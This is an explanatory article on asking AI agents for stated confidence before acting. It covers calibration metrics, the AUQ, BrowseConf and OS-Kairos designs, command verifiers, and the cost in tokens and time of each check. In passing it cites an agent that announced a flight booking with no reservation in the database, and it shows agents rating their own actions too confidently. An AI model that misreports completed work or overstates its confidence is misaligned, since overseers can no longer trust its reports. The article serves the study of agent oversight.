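# Asking an AI agent how confident it is in each decision: what the check costs and whether its answer can be used

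## Agents, stated confidence and calibration

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web search or a command line and reading the results before it chooses the next step. People use agents to write software, research questions, handle customer requests and operate ordinary computer programs. An agent can go wrong at any step, and an early mistake is hard to find because later steps build on its result. One safeguard is to ask the model how likely each decision is to be right, and to stop, retry or call a person when the probability is low. How much this helps depends on how good the probabilities are. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give very different results for the same set of probabilities.

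### A bug fix in forty steps

Suppose a website's login page lets people in when they leave the password field empty, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. (The bug is an example from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.) The agent searches the code for "password", opens two files, reads the function that checks logins, edits it, runs the tests, finds that one fails, and edits again. Say it takes forty steps in all. A step, or decision, is one action that the agent chooses, such as a search, a file edit or a test run. In other tasks it might be a payment or an email. The trajectory is the full sequence of steps and results in one attempt at the task. A second attempt would probably give a different trajectory, since a model's output varies from run to run.

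The model only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions. It runs the tools, feeds the results back and applies rules to whatever the model proposes. A rule that holds back an action when the model's confidence in it is low would go in the harness, where it could sit alongside rules like those in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which built a harness from scratch. In that harness, a permission layer classifies each action on the files as "allow", "ask" or "deny". After an edit to a Python file, a quick automatic test looks for syntax errors and undefined names. If the agent keeps repeating an identical call, the harness inserts a reminder.

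Grading confidence also requires knowing which decisions were right. This is fairly easy to establish for the whole task, for example by checking that the login page now rejects empty passwords and the other tests still pass. Anthropic's guide recommends looking at the final state of the environment, since an agent can announce that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Single steps, such as opening the second file, are harder to judge. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a step achieved its local goal may depend on what happens later, and that steps in the middle of a trajectory often have no label. It also proves that good ratings for every step need not combine into a good rating for the whole task. The definitions below take the labels as given.

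### Stated confidence and two other signals

Stated confidence, which papers mostly call verbalised confidence, is a probability of being right, or of succeeding, that the model writes out on request. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks the model for its best guess and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess is to be right. In the login example, the harness could ask how likely a proposed edit is to work, and the model might write 0.9. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in that process guarantees that nine in ten edits rated 0.9 will work.

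A confidence score can also come from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a score without asking the model for one. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) computes this product for an agent's tool calls, leaving out tokens that only carry formatting.

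A token score applies only to one string of characters in one context. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but are different strings with different probabilities. Context has an even larger effect. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score (a geometric mean over the tokens, so that longer answers are not penalized) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Some providers also do not expose these probabilities. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) cite the Claude models as an example and give this lack of access as one reason to study stated confidence.

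One can also ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If eight out of ten answers match, the agreement is 80%. According to Lin and colleagues, this multiplies the compute needed for inference by the number of samples, whereas a rating written alongside an action adds little. Agreement is also hard to define for actions. Two different database queries may return the same rows, and two identical calls may return different results if something has changed in between, so a harness needs task-specific knowledge to tell whether two proposed steps are equivalent.

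A result about one of these signals may well not carry over to another. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this on five Qwen2.5 models, which are small by current standards (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). Raw stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.086) with agreement among samples or with a classifier reading the models' internal activations.

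### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Ratings are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the decisions rated 80% turn out right, and likewise at every other level. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the actual success rate. If an agent's ratings average 92% and it is right 70% of the time, its overconfidence is 22 percentage points. Language models tend to be overconfident.

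Discrimination is high when right decisions get higher confidence ratings than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers are. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains that calibration means getting the average error rate right, while discrimination means identifying which particular answers are errors. A check on an agent's decisions needs discrimination because its purpose is to select some decisions for a closer look.

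Now for the formulas. Take $N$ decisions. Let $c_i$ be the stated confidence in decision $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Sort the decisions into groups with similar ratings, so that group $k$ holds $n_k$ decisions with average rating $\bar c_k$ and success rate $\bar y_k$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of the groups:

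$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar c_k - \bar y_k\right|$$

A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration. Sorting the stated confidence levels into ten groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) is a common convention, but Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of groups can change which of two methods scores better.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between rating and outcome, and lower is better:

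$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If a decision has a true chance $q$ of being right and the agent rates it $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. For a decision with an 80% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.16 for a rating of 80% and 0.1825 for a rating of 95%.

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and a split dating from 1973 separates them again. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for forecasting agents, write it out in full. With $\bar y$ for the overall success rate,

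$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar c_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

This decomposition is exact if all ratings within a group are equal, and otherwise approximate. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent is right, so changing the ratings doesn't affect it. Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gap between each group's average rating and its success rate, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the overall rate, and a high value is good. If decisions succeed equally often whether they are rated 60% or 90%, the ratings don't distinguish likely successes from likely failures, and resolution is zero.

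AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong prediction at random, bet that the right one has the higher rating, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $N_1$ right decisions and $N_0$ wrong ones, and with ties counting half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\right)$$

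An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't change if every rating is too high but the order is correct. For the same reason, a correction that preserves the order can repair calibration but can't improve the ranking.

### Ten decisions, two raters

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions and gets seven right. Rater A states 70% confidence in every decision. Rater B states 95% confidence in each of the seven right decisions and 85% in each of the three wrong ones.

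| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 22 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |
| of which uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| of which reliability (added) | 0 | 0.2185 |
| of which resolution (subtracted) | 0 | 0.21 |

If each of Rater B's two ratings is its own group, the ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. This is more than the overconfidence of 0.22 because the ratings on the right decisions are five points too low, which partly offsets the other ratings in a plain average. Groups 20 points wide would put 85% and 95% together, and the ECE would fall to 0.22 even though no rating had changed. AUROC compares each right decision with each wrong one, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Rater B rates the right decision higher in every pair, while Rater A rates both the same and gets half credit for each pair.

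Rater B's ratings are more useful to a harness, even though Rater A is perfect by ECE, Rater B is terrible, and the Brier score also puts Rater A slightly ahead. A threshold of 90% on Rater B's ratings sends exactly the three wrong decisions to review, while any threshold on Rater A's sends either all ten or none, because Rater A gives every decision 70%. Subramani and colleagues discuss the same constant 70% rater for tool calls and call it "mostly useless".

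Rater B's bias still matters, because an engineer who took the ratings at face value might set the harness to stop whenever confidence fell below 80%, and that rule would never trigger. To use Rater B's ratings, someone has to learn from past outcomes that 85% is a bad sign. On these ten decisions, a two-line table that reads 95% as right and 85% as wrong would bring the Brier score down to zero, although ten cases are too few to make the table trustworthy. No such table is possible for Rater A, which gives every decision the same rating.

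A real model's stated confidence can also get the better ECE by behaving somewhat like Rater A. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), and so the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its resolution was lower because the stated ratings, once calibrated, clustered near the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, they never rose above 50%. These were single questions rather than an agent's steps, so the differences may not be the same size for agents.

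Real confidence scores don't rank decisions as perfectly as Rater B's either. Suppose Rater B slips once and gives 95% to one of the three wrong decisions. AUROC drops to 17.5/21, or 0.83, and the 90% threshold catches two of the three errors. That would still be a good result by the standards of the literature, since Yona and colleagues find that AUROC for factual question answering mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85, across various ways of measuring confidence. They also simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, for a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only from about 0.95. A harness can have the decisions it flags reviewed instead of discarding them, but the reviews will include decisions that were right.

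## What a confidence check on a decision consists of

A confidence check asks for stated confidence in a decision and uses the answer to determine what happens next. The designer must choose what to ask, when to ask it, who answers, and what happens when the stated confidence is low. Published designs make these choices differently. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (AUQ; Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent reconsider any step in which it states low confidence. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) restarts a whole web search when the agent states low confidence in its final answer. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a phone agent to score its own actions and call a person when a score is low.

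| | AUQ | BrowseConf | OS-Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How confident are you? (at every step) | Is your final answer correct? | How good is this action? |
| Timing | Before the harness runs the action | After a whole attempt | Before the harness runs the action |
| Who answers | The agent | The agent | The agent, after training on another model's scores |
| A low answer triggers | Reflection on the step | A new attempt | A call to a person |

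### The four choices

The wording of the question matters because an action can be sensible even when the task is going badly. In the login example, 95% may be a fair rating for opening the second file even if the agent has only a 50% chance of fixing the bug. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one prompt to ask web research agents how likely a search was to return relevant information, and another to ask how likely the current line of work was to end in the correct answer.

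AUQ prompts the agent for "your confidence level" without specifying what the confidence is in. A log from Zhang and colleagues shows why this could matter. An agent without the check had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp in a simulated house. It found the bowl but no lamp, and spent the rest of its fifty steps looking around the desk and picking up, examining and putting down the bowl. Its confidence ratings stayed between 0.65 and 0.95 throughout. These ratings make sense as judgements of single actions, which mostly worked, but were far too high as forecasts of whether it would complete the task.

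A harness can hold back an action only if it receives the agent's confidence rating before the action runs. In AUQ and OS-Kairos, the agent writes its action first and its rating second, but the harness reads both before it runs anything, so it can still hold the action back. The order may affect the rating, however. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, suspects that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it. Asking after the agent has seen the result gives it more evidence, such as a failed test, but by then the action has had its effect.

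The agent can answer in its own context, or the harness can show the record to a fresh copy of the model. Li and colleagues tried the fresh copy with a prompt that presents the record as a trajectory to review and requests only a probability. For the one model they tested this way, the overall pattern was much the same with either method, and ratings predicted failure poorly in the middle of a task and well at the end. They also had GLM-5.1 monitor GLM-4.7's searches. Halfway through the tasks, GLM-5.1's assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own ratings. At the end, GLM-4.7's own ratings were better (0.93 against 0.81). GLM-5.1 was a newer model and looked for specific patterns such as repeated failed searches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a separate rater.

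When an agent reports low confidence, the possible responses differ mainly in how much new information they bring in. An agent that reflects works with the information it already has. A new attempt may turn up different web pages. Users can supply preferences they left out of the request, and a person who takes over brings their own ability to do the task.

### AUQ: reflecting on a doubtful step

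AUQ adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at every step. After its action, the agent must write a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation that covers its concerns, any missing information and the alternatives it considered. The harness then does the following:

1. It compares the rating with a threshold, which is 0.85 by default and 0.95 for research reports. If the rating reaches the threshold, the harness runs the action.
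2. Otherwise, it sends the agent its own proposal and explanation and requests a new response that addresses the concerns. It does this three times in parallel, with a sampling setting that makes the replies vary. A reply with a rating still below the threshold goes back for revision, for at most three rounds.
3. It gives each distinct action among the replies a score that combines confidence with agreement.
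4. If the agent has been working with only its last five steps in view and the best score is below the threshold, the harness restores the full history and repeats the reflection once.
5. It runs the action with the highest score and adds the action, rating and explanation to the history, where the agent sees them at later steps.

With $N$ replies, where reply $k$ proposes action $a_k$ with confidence $c_k$, the score of an action $a$ is

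$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k \equiv a]$$

where $\equiv$ means that two actions amount to the same thing. Suppose two replies propose going to the shelf, with ratings of 0.85 and 0.80, and one proposes examining the desk, with 0.95. The shelf scores 0.55 and the desk 0.32, so agreement beats the single highest rating. Two matching replies out of three can't score above 0.67, which is below any threshold that Zhang and colleagues tried. If the harness applies step 4 to this score, any disagreement among the three replies brings back the full history.

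When reflection ends, the harness runs the best candidate even if its rating is still too low, so nothing in this procedure makes the agent stop.

In the desk lamp task, the agent with AUQ at one point proposed to look around the desk again, with a confidence of 0.80. It explained that it could see the bowl but no lamp, and that looking again was unlikely to help. After reflection it went to a shelf instead, and it finished the task in ten actions. With a threshold of 0.8, which Li and colleagues used when they reproduced AUQ, the agent would have taken the useless action. Two earlier reflections in the same log only changed "examine desk" to "look" and then back again, but each raised the rating from 0.8 to 0.9.

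On 140 household tasks of this kind, from a benchmark called ALFWorld, AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. It solved 20 tasks that the plain agent failed and failed 5 that the plain agent solved. Most of the gain came from the reflection. Reflecting without keeping the ratings in the history reached 72.9%, while keeping the ratings without reflecting reached 65.7%, only three tasks more than the plain agent. Having the agent double-check every step, without a rating or an explanation to guide it, reached 66.4%. So reflecting selectively and on a stated concern seems to help.

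Reflection can also lead an agent to abandon a correct decision. In one of the failures, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but a slightly low rating triggered reflection. The agent then considered that the pen might be a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that reflection raised the rating in 91.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the settings, and often raised it more in tasks that failed than in tasks that succeeded. A higher rating after reflection is therefore weak evidence that the new action is better.

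### BrowseConf: starting the task again

BrowseConf has the agent state its confidence once per attempt. The agent answers a question that takes many web searches and adds a whole number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is that the answer is correct. The same prompt forbids it to reply that it couldn't find an answer, so the number is its main way to express doubt.

If the number reaches the threshold, the harness returns the answer. Otherwise it starts a new attempt, up to a total of ten, and if none reaches the threshold, it returns the answer with the highest rating. An attempt that fills the model's context window counts as a failure and gets a rating of −1. Ou and colleagues fitted the threshold on 500 separate questions with known answers. It can be high enough that a rating of 92 triggers a restart, as happened in one of their examples.

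The variants differ in what they pass to a new attempt. BrowseConf-Zero starts from scratch, BrowseConf-Summary provides a summary of the evidence so far, and BrowseConf-Neg lists the earlier answers as incorrect and requests a different one.

In one task, the agent had to find a short film about a bullied high schooler, with the director identified only by clues about their relatives and other work. On its first attempt, the agent took more than 70 steps and answered *Dead Kids*, although it had noted in its reasoning that this was a feature film. It rated its confidence in that answer at 82. The harness then restarted the task from scratch, and after 18 steps the agent gave the correct answer, *Lipstick*, with a confidence rating of 96.

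In the example with the rating of 92, by contrast, the first answer was right, and a summary of the evidence helped the agent recognize this on its second attempt. BrowseConf-Neg would have listed that answer as incorrect, though its prompt lets the agent repeat an answer that turns out to be correct. According to Ou and colleagues, summaries carry the opposite risk, because a summary of a wrong attempt can make the agent overconfident in the same wrong answer.

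On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got 33.8% right in one attempt. BrowseConf-Neg raised this to 54.5% with an average of 3.87 attempts, while a majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. At least one of ten attempts was right for 70.3% of the questions, so confidence ratings that always identified a right answer would have raised accuracy considerably further. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese version of the benchmark, voting did slightly better than the best BrowseConf variant (59.9% against 59.2%) but used about three times as many attempts. Li and colleagues compared BrowseConf-Neg with AUQ on research questions and got higher accuracy from restarting, with a similar number of steps.

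### OS-Kairos: calling a person

OS-Kairos operates phone apps by tapping, scrolling and typing. Cheng and colleagues started from an existing 7-billion-parameter agent and had it attempt tasks on real phones while GPT-4o acted as a critic. At each step the critic proposed its own action and scored the agent's action from 1 to 5. The framework ran the agent's action if it scored 5 and the critic's action otherwise. The researchers then trained the agent on these records to write an action followed by a score.

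The agent hands a step to a person whenever the score falls below a threshold. It works alone at the lowest threshold and always asks for help at the highest. The score is a grade, not a probability, so judging whether a 4 is overconfident requires first counting how often actions with a 4 succeed.

The training was probably necessary for a model this small. When Cheng and colleagues prompted the original agent to ask for help, it completed 10% of the tasks in their difficult test set, down from 14% without the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters are worse at stating useful confidence.

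On 50 live tasks, the original agent completed 26%. OS-Kairos completed 32% with help from GPT-4o and 70% with help from a person. GPT-4o completed only 36% by itself, so its help could add little. The 70% measures the agent and the person together, and part of it is the person's work.

### Audits and verification

A calibration audit collects many past ratings, establishes which decisions were right and computes measures such as ECE and AUROC. It needs outcomes, which aren't yet known when a check is made, so it can't affect the decisions being rated. Matsnev, for example, grouped GPT-5.1's attempts at five sets of agent tasks by their final rating and plotted how often each group succeeded. Success rates were lower than the ratings in every plot. An engineer can tell from these plots that the ratings are too high, but not which attempt went wrong.

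An audit can supply the threshold for a check, as the 500 questions did for BrowseConf. If the agent already has a check, the auditor also has to decide which ratings to score. AUQ replaces a low rating with a later one that is nearly always higher, but the first rating determines whether the agent reconsiders.

Verification tests a decision without relying on a model's opinion of it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a verifier for the shell commands that coding agents use to run programs. It checks the syntax with the shell's own parser, checks that the program exists on the machine, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text, all without calling a model. Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. A fifth of the commands were valid, and the rest were split equally among four kinds of error. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid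 commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

Every false alarm came from the options test, when the verifier missed a real option in the help text. The tests for syntax and missing programs raised no false alarms and caught every error of those two kinds, which make up half the errors in the benchmark. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail these two tests and only warning about unknown options. Skipping one ambiguous form of option cut false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors.

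False alarms would matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where 80% of commands are invalid. If only 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands (5%) were invalid, the full verifier would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 valid commands, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

The verifier can only establish that a command is valid. A command that deletes the wrong folder passes if its syntax is correct, and so would a well-formed edit that lets everyone log in without a password. A confidence check at least covers errors like these. However, verification can catch errors in carrying out a decision, even when the agent was right to be confident in the decision itself. Althoubi also studied edits that specify their target by line number. After other changes had shifted the file by one line, 99.1% of these edits went to the wrong place without any error message. Edits that quote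 the text to replace avoided this problem when the software required an exact, unambiguous match, because it rejected any edit it couldn't place.

### Unclear requests and irreversible actions

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a shirt without naming a colour or size. The agent picks a blue one and states a 30% chance that it is what the user wants. That estimate may be perfectly calibrated, but the agent can't find out the user's favourite colour by reflecting or trying again. AUQ's reflection raised confidence ratings so regularly that it might well turn a justified 30% into an unjustified 90%. Another agent might state 95% for the same shirt because it matches the request as worded, and then the check wouldn't trigger.

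Matsnev addresses this by asking the agent for two ratings. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing). If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask the user. It rates its confidence in the action separately. The incompleteness rating is still a confidence check because a stated number determines what the agent does, but it measures doubt about the request, which only the user can resolve.

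Matsnev tested the idea by removing details from half of the tasks in a simulated web shop and in ALFWorld. The agents in the comparison could also ask the user questions, but they gave only a single confidence rating. On average over five models, the separate rating identified incomplete requests better in both settings, but the results varied a lot between models. In the shop, GLM-4.7 queried 83% of the incomplete requests, up from 30%, and 69% of its questions were warranted. GPT-5.1 queried only about one in ten with either prompt. Asking for the separate rating can also interfere with the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 was already good at spotting incomplete requests, but its success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 54% to 23%.

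Even justified confidence may not be enough reason to take an irreversible action. A payment and a web search that the agent rates at 97% confidence would both pass every threshold that Zhang and colleagues tested, but a wrong search wastes a few seconds, while a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Stated confidence covers only the chance of being right, so the harness has to account for the stakes. It could apply a higher threshold to payments, or send all of them to a person, as the "ask" category in Fan and colleagues' harness would allow. Sending every payment to a person is not a confidence check, because the rating doesn't affect the decision.

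AUQ uses one threshold for all steps of a task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could be more cautious about actions that spend money, which they describe as lowering the threshold. But AUQ triggers reflection when a rating falls below the threshold, so more caution would mean raising it.

Irreversible actions also limit when the check can happen. Restarting works for web research because, as Li and colleagues point out, searches and page visits mostly read information. A coding agent's commands can create files and change code that later steps depend on, so a new attempt may have to start from whatever the last one left behind. Before the harness sends a payment, the agent has to state its confidence and any review has to finish.

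## What one check costs

A confidence check can add ten tokens to a reply the agent was already writing, or it can repeat the whole task several times. Between these extremes, the cost depends mostly on how much text the model has to reread before answering and whether the developer charges full price for the rereading.

Suppose an agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026. It works for 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its context (the text the model reads before it writes). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. Text the model has processed recently costs $0.20 per million tokens to read again, because Anthropic keeps a processed copy in a cache.

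### A number alongside the action

The cheapest method is to have the agent rate its confidence as part of each action, which needs no extra model call. Li and colleagues added a field for the rating to every tool call, with an instruction of about 90 words on when to give a low number. The agent writes perhaps ten more tokens per step, and the model re-reads the instruction and earlier ratings at the cached price. Over 50 steps, this adds about 3 cents.

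AUQ also requires an explanation at every step. If the rating and explanation together take 100 tokens per step, the total cost is about 28 cents, mostly for generating those tokens.

### A separate call after every step

A separate call costs more because the model has to read the whole history before it can judge the latest step. If each step adds $g$ tokens, the history after step $k$ is $kg$ tokens long, so checks after all $N$ steps read

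$$g + 2g + \dots + Ng = \frac{gN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With $g = 2{,}000$ and $N = 50$ that is 2.55 million, while one check at the end reads 100,000. Checking every step therefore means reading 25.5 times as much as checking once. The total grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so a 100-step task would need 10.1 million tokens.

| | One check at the end | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|
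| Tokens read | 100,000 | 2.55 million |
| Reading at full price | $0.80 | $20.40 |
| Reading at the cached price | $0.02 | $0.51 |
| Reasoning, at 1,000 tokens per check | $0.04 | $2.00 |

The question and the ten-token answer add about 6 cents over 50 checks.

The cached price applies only to text that matches an earlier call from the beginning. A harness meets this condition if it adds its question to the end of the agent's context. The newest step won't be in the cache yet, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists storing new text at 1.25 times the normal reading price. But the agent's next call would have stored that text anyway, so the total hardly changes.

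A checker with its own instructions at the top can't use the agent's cache, but it can build its own. It would store 100,000 tokens for $1.00 and re-read 2.45 million for $0.49. The cache lasts five minutes by default, so it could expire during a slow test run. Storing text for an hour costs twice the normal reading price.

Showing the checker only part of the history can cost more than showing it everything. If it sees only the last five steps, it reads 480,000 tokens in total, but the text starts at a different place each time, so the cache no longer matches. At full price those tokens cost $3.84, over seven times as much as reading the complete history from the cache.

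Anthropic cut the price of re-reading by 75% when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A few months earlier, at the old rate of $1 per million tokens, the 50 checks would have cost $2.55 to read. They would cost the same at the cached rate in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for a model that OpenAI has since updated. OpenAI also doubles its reading prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a length this agent would reach after 136 steps.

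Because re-reading is so cheap, reasoning can easily cost more. Many models reason at length before they answer, and developers charge for the reasoning as written text even if they hide it. On Fable 5.2, writing one token costs as much as re-reading 200. The average check in the example re-reads 51,000 tokens, so 255 tokens of reasoning would double its cost. Limiting the reasoning would save more than shortening the history, but it might make the ratings worse.

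Using a smaller model for the checks also saves money mainly on reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs the same as Fable 5.2 for cached tokens, but $10 instead of $40 per million output tokens. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per check, the 50 checks would cost about $1.24 on Sonnet 5.5 with its own cache, and $2.51 on Fable 5.2.

If the agent writes 500 tokens per step, its own work costs about $2.45 per run. Separate checks without reasoning add a little under a quarter to that cost. If each check includes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, together they roughly double it.

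### A fresh reviewer or repeated runs

A fresh reviewer is itself an agent that opens files and searches the code before it gives a probability, so its cost includes its own growing context. Thirteen steps the same size as the agent's would cost about 50 cents on Fable 5.2. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar cost of $0.23 to $0.52 per review with older models. One such review at the end of a task is affordable, but 50 of them would cost about ten times as much as the task.

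Measuring agreement among complete runs costs the most. Li and colleagues used eight runs per task, which would add seven runs and about $17 in the example. Each run also needs its own copy of the environment. Otherwise, the agents would edit the same files and send the same payment eight times. A harness can avoid needing these copies by sampling only the next action seven more times and comparing the proposed actions before running any of them. Doing this at every step would still cost about $10.

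| | Extra calls | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | Added delay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number alongside each action | 0 | about 20,000 | 500 | Under a second per step | $0.03 |
| Separate call after each step | 50 | 2.55 million | 500 (50,500 with reasoning) | Seconds per step, more with reasoning | $0.57 ($2.57 with reasoning) |
| One fresh reviewer at the end | 13 | about 150,000 | 6,500 | 13 calls in a row | about $0.50 |
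| Seven more runs | 350 | 17 million | 175,000 | Little if the runs are parallel | about $17 |

Running the agent more times doesn't reliably give a better signal. Li and colleagues compared ten measures of agreement among eight runs with the confidence rating the agent gave at the end of a single run. For both models they tested, the single rating had a higher AUROC than all ten measures on the two web research benchmarks. Some agreement measures did better than the single rating on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

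### Measured costs

A separate call can be very cheap if the context is short. *PowerLens* (2026) describes an agent that manages a phone's power settings and verifies its decisions with a separate call. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, that call used 2,518 input tokens and 76 output tokens, took 2.4 seconds and cost $0.0009, about a fifth of the time and money for the whole decision. The same call would cost about $0.023 on Fable 5.2 without a cache.

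The overhead is larger when the results of the checks stay in the agent's context. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured tool-using agents that made extra calls for planning and verification and had to revise blocked actions. On average, these agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls but used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, because later calls had to re-read the planning and verification messages. Some runs used far more tokens than average. With GLM-4-9B, a small model, the top 5% of runs each used at least 355,000. The formula above does not account for check results that stay in context. If each check left a 1,000-token critique in the history, $g$ would rise from 2,000 to 3,000, and the agent and the checker would each have about 50% more to read.

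A low rating can also lead to far more computation than the question that produced it. In AUQ, it triggers three to nine extra calls, or up to eighteen if the harness restores the full history and reflects again. Zhang and colleagues compared success rates with the number of calls at different thresholds and found the best balance at about 0.9. At 0.95, the agent began to double-check trivial steps, which sharply increased the number of calls for little gain in success rate.

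They also found that reflection sometimes pays for itself by ending a futile loop early, as it did in the desk lamp task.

### When the check takes as long as the work it saves

A check takes time as well as money, so one meant to save time must save more than it takes. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) worked this out in *Know Before You Fetch* for a question-answering system that retrieves passages only when the model is unsure. The model first answers from memory, and the probabilities of the answer's tokens serve as its confidence. This is a token score rather than stated confidence, but the time is counted the same way. If confidence is high, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it retrieves passages and the model answers again.

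So every question pays for the trial answer, or probe, and the uncertain ones pay for a second answer as well. Let $P$ be the time for the probe and $R$ the time to retrieve passages and answer with them. A system that skips retrieval for a share $s$ of questions takes $P + (1-s)R$ on average, while one that always retrieves takes $R$. Skipping saves time only if

$$s > \frac{P}{R}$$

On one set of trivia questions, the confidence probe took Qwen3-8B 107 milliseconds, while retrieving and reading one passage took 146. To make up for the time spent on the probe, the system would have to skip retrieval for 73% of the questions. Across all seven settings, this break-even share ranged from 73% to 96% with one passage and from 39% to 67% with five passages. Most of the probe's time goes into writing the response, which takes about 27 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-8B and 49 for the larger Qwen3-32B.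 Prompt length matters much less.

Most of the gains disappeared once the time spent on the check was counted. With a limit of half a passage per question on average, choosing by confidence beat the best simple rule in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. When Dong and colleagues instead gave both methods the same amount of time, choosing by confidence still did better in three settings but did worse in the other four, including the one where it had led by 7.5 points and now trailed by 6.1.

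With a limit of two passages, the system skipped retrieval for at least 60% of questions in the three settings where confidence still helped, so the probe mostly took the place of retrieval. Retrieved passages also often turned right answers into wrong ones in these settings, which made skipping them more useful. The largest remaining gain was 4.4 points. Two of the three settings used Qwen3-32B, and for that model the size of the gain depended on how strictly the researchers graded the answers.

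An agent that writes its rating alongside an action avoids most of this problem, because it has to write the action anyway. A separate call can also save more time than it takes. A 2.4-second check before each ten-minute test run saves as much time as it takes if it lets the agent skip 0.4% of the runs, assuming the agent skips the right ones.

### Waiting, false alarms and tired reviewers

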